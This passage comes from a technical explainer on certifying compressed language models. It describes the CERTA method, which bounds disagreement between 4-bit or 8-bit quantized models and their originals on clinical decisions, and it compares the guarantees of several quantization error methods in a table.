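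The margin test would need a proved limit on how far the logits can move. CERTA instead learns a threshold from calibration decisions on which both models have run. Suppose 1,000 of these decisions lie above a proposed threshold and the models disagree on 30. The observed disagreement rate is 3%, and the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper limit is about 3.8% at 90% confidence, so the threshold is acceptable for a target of 5%. With 45 disagreements, the upper limit would exceed 5% and the threshold would have to rise.

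Such a limit applies to future decisions only if they resemble the calibration decisions. The usual formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new decisions together would not change their joint probability. The binomial calculation also requires the decisions to be independent draws from one population. A hospital with different patients, or a new style of clinical note, could violate these conditions without any visible sign. Lazem and Teahan use only one decision per patient in their formal procedure because several decisions about one patient may be related.

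The experiment ran 11 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 2,500 decisions, half for calibration and half for testing, with no patient in both halves. The table shows the share of decisions that the compressed model could make on its own with a 5% target.

| Compression | Share certified, across the 11 models |
|---|---|
| 8 bits, round-to-nearest | 99.8% to 100% |
| 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 0% to about 94% |
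| 4 bits, NF4 | 82.2% to 100% |

NF4 is a 4-bit format whose 16 values are spaced to suit weights that follow a bell curve. The models disagreed on at most 3.9% of the certified decisions in the test half at each model's chosen setting, within the 5% target.

The 8-bit test showed that the decisions tolerate the rounding, but it saved no memory because it stored the rounded weights in 16 bits. LLM.int8(), which does save memory, gave degenerate outputs on two 70-billion-parameter models, and CERTA certified none of their decisions. Analyzing ΔW alone would not have revealed this failure, because the error was in how the software converted the activations.

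The average resource use per decision depends on how often the original model is needed. If a 4-bit model handles 82.2% of decisions and the original 16-bit model handles the rest, the average is 0.822 × 4/16 + 0.178, or about 38% of the original's. The guarantee requires the original model to remain available.

A 5% limit on disagreement with the original model over all decisions can still allow a much higher rate in one class. The original OpenBioLLM-70B disagreed with 17.4% of the rejections made by a 4-bit copy. Six combinations of model and class exceeded 5% in this way. Four of them involved rejections, and a wrong rejection removes a finding from the record.

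Lazem and Teahan fix this with a separate threshold for each class, but a class may have too few examples to set one. Even with no disagreements, it takes 45 calibration decisions to bring the upper limit on the disagreement rate to 5% at 90% confidence. Three models had to pass all their rejections to the original model, two because the class was too small and one because it contained too many disagreements.

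Choosing a threshold on the same data used to certify it also weakens the guarantee, and the analysis behind the shares in the table does this. With separate thresholds for each class, its estimate of the average cost is 26% to 40% of the original's. A stricter procedure, which chooses and certifies thresholds on separate data, gives 27% to 48%. Only the stricter procedure carries the formal 90% confidence.

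The certificate covers agreement with the original model, so a wrong decision counts as a success if the copy repeats it. It also can't protect rare inputs, such as harmful requests, unless they have their own class. Each clinical decision is a single choice between two options, whereas a generated answer contains hundreds of choices, each depending on the earlier ones.

### The claims side by side

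| Guarantee | What it limits | Main assumptions | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ layer bound (Chen and colleagues) | Total squared error of one output on calibration data | No clipping | New text, later layers |
| Random rounding (Zhang and colleagues) | Largest error in one layer on calibration data, with high probability | Grid without ends | New text, later layers |
| Correcting inherited error (Guo) | Mean squared output error, compared with no correction | Linear layers, zero-mean errors, strengths set in advance | Attention, most ReLU networks, new text |
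| Probabilistic propagation (Houache and colleagues) | Output error on all but a small share of inputs | True mean and variance known | The remaining inputs, errors in the estimates |
| Linearity theorem (Malinovskii and colleagues) | Approximate expected rise in perplexity | Small, random, zero-mean errors | Individual texts, large errors |
| Run-time certificate (Calver) | Error of one attention head at one step | Original keys and values kept | Later layers, compressed weights |
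| CERTA (Lazem and Teahan) | Share of certified decisions that differ from the original's | New decisions come from the calibration population | Individual decisions, correctness, changed populations |
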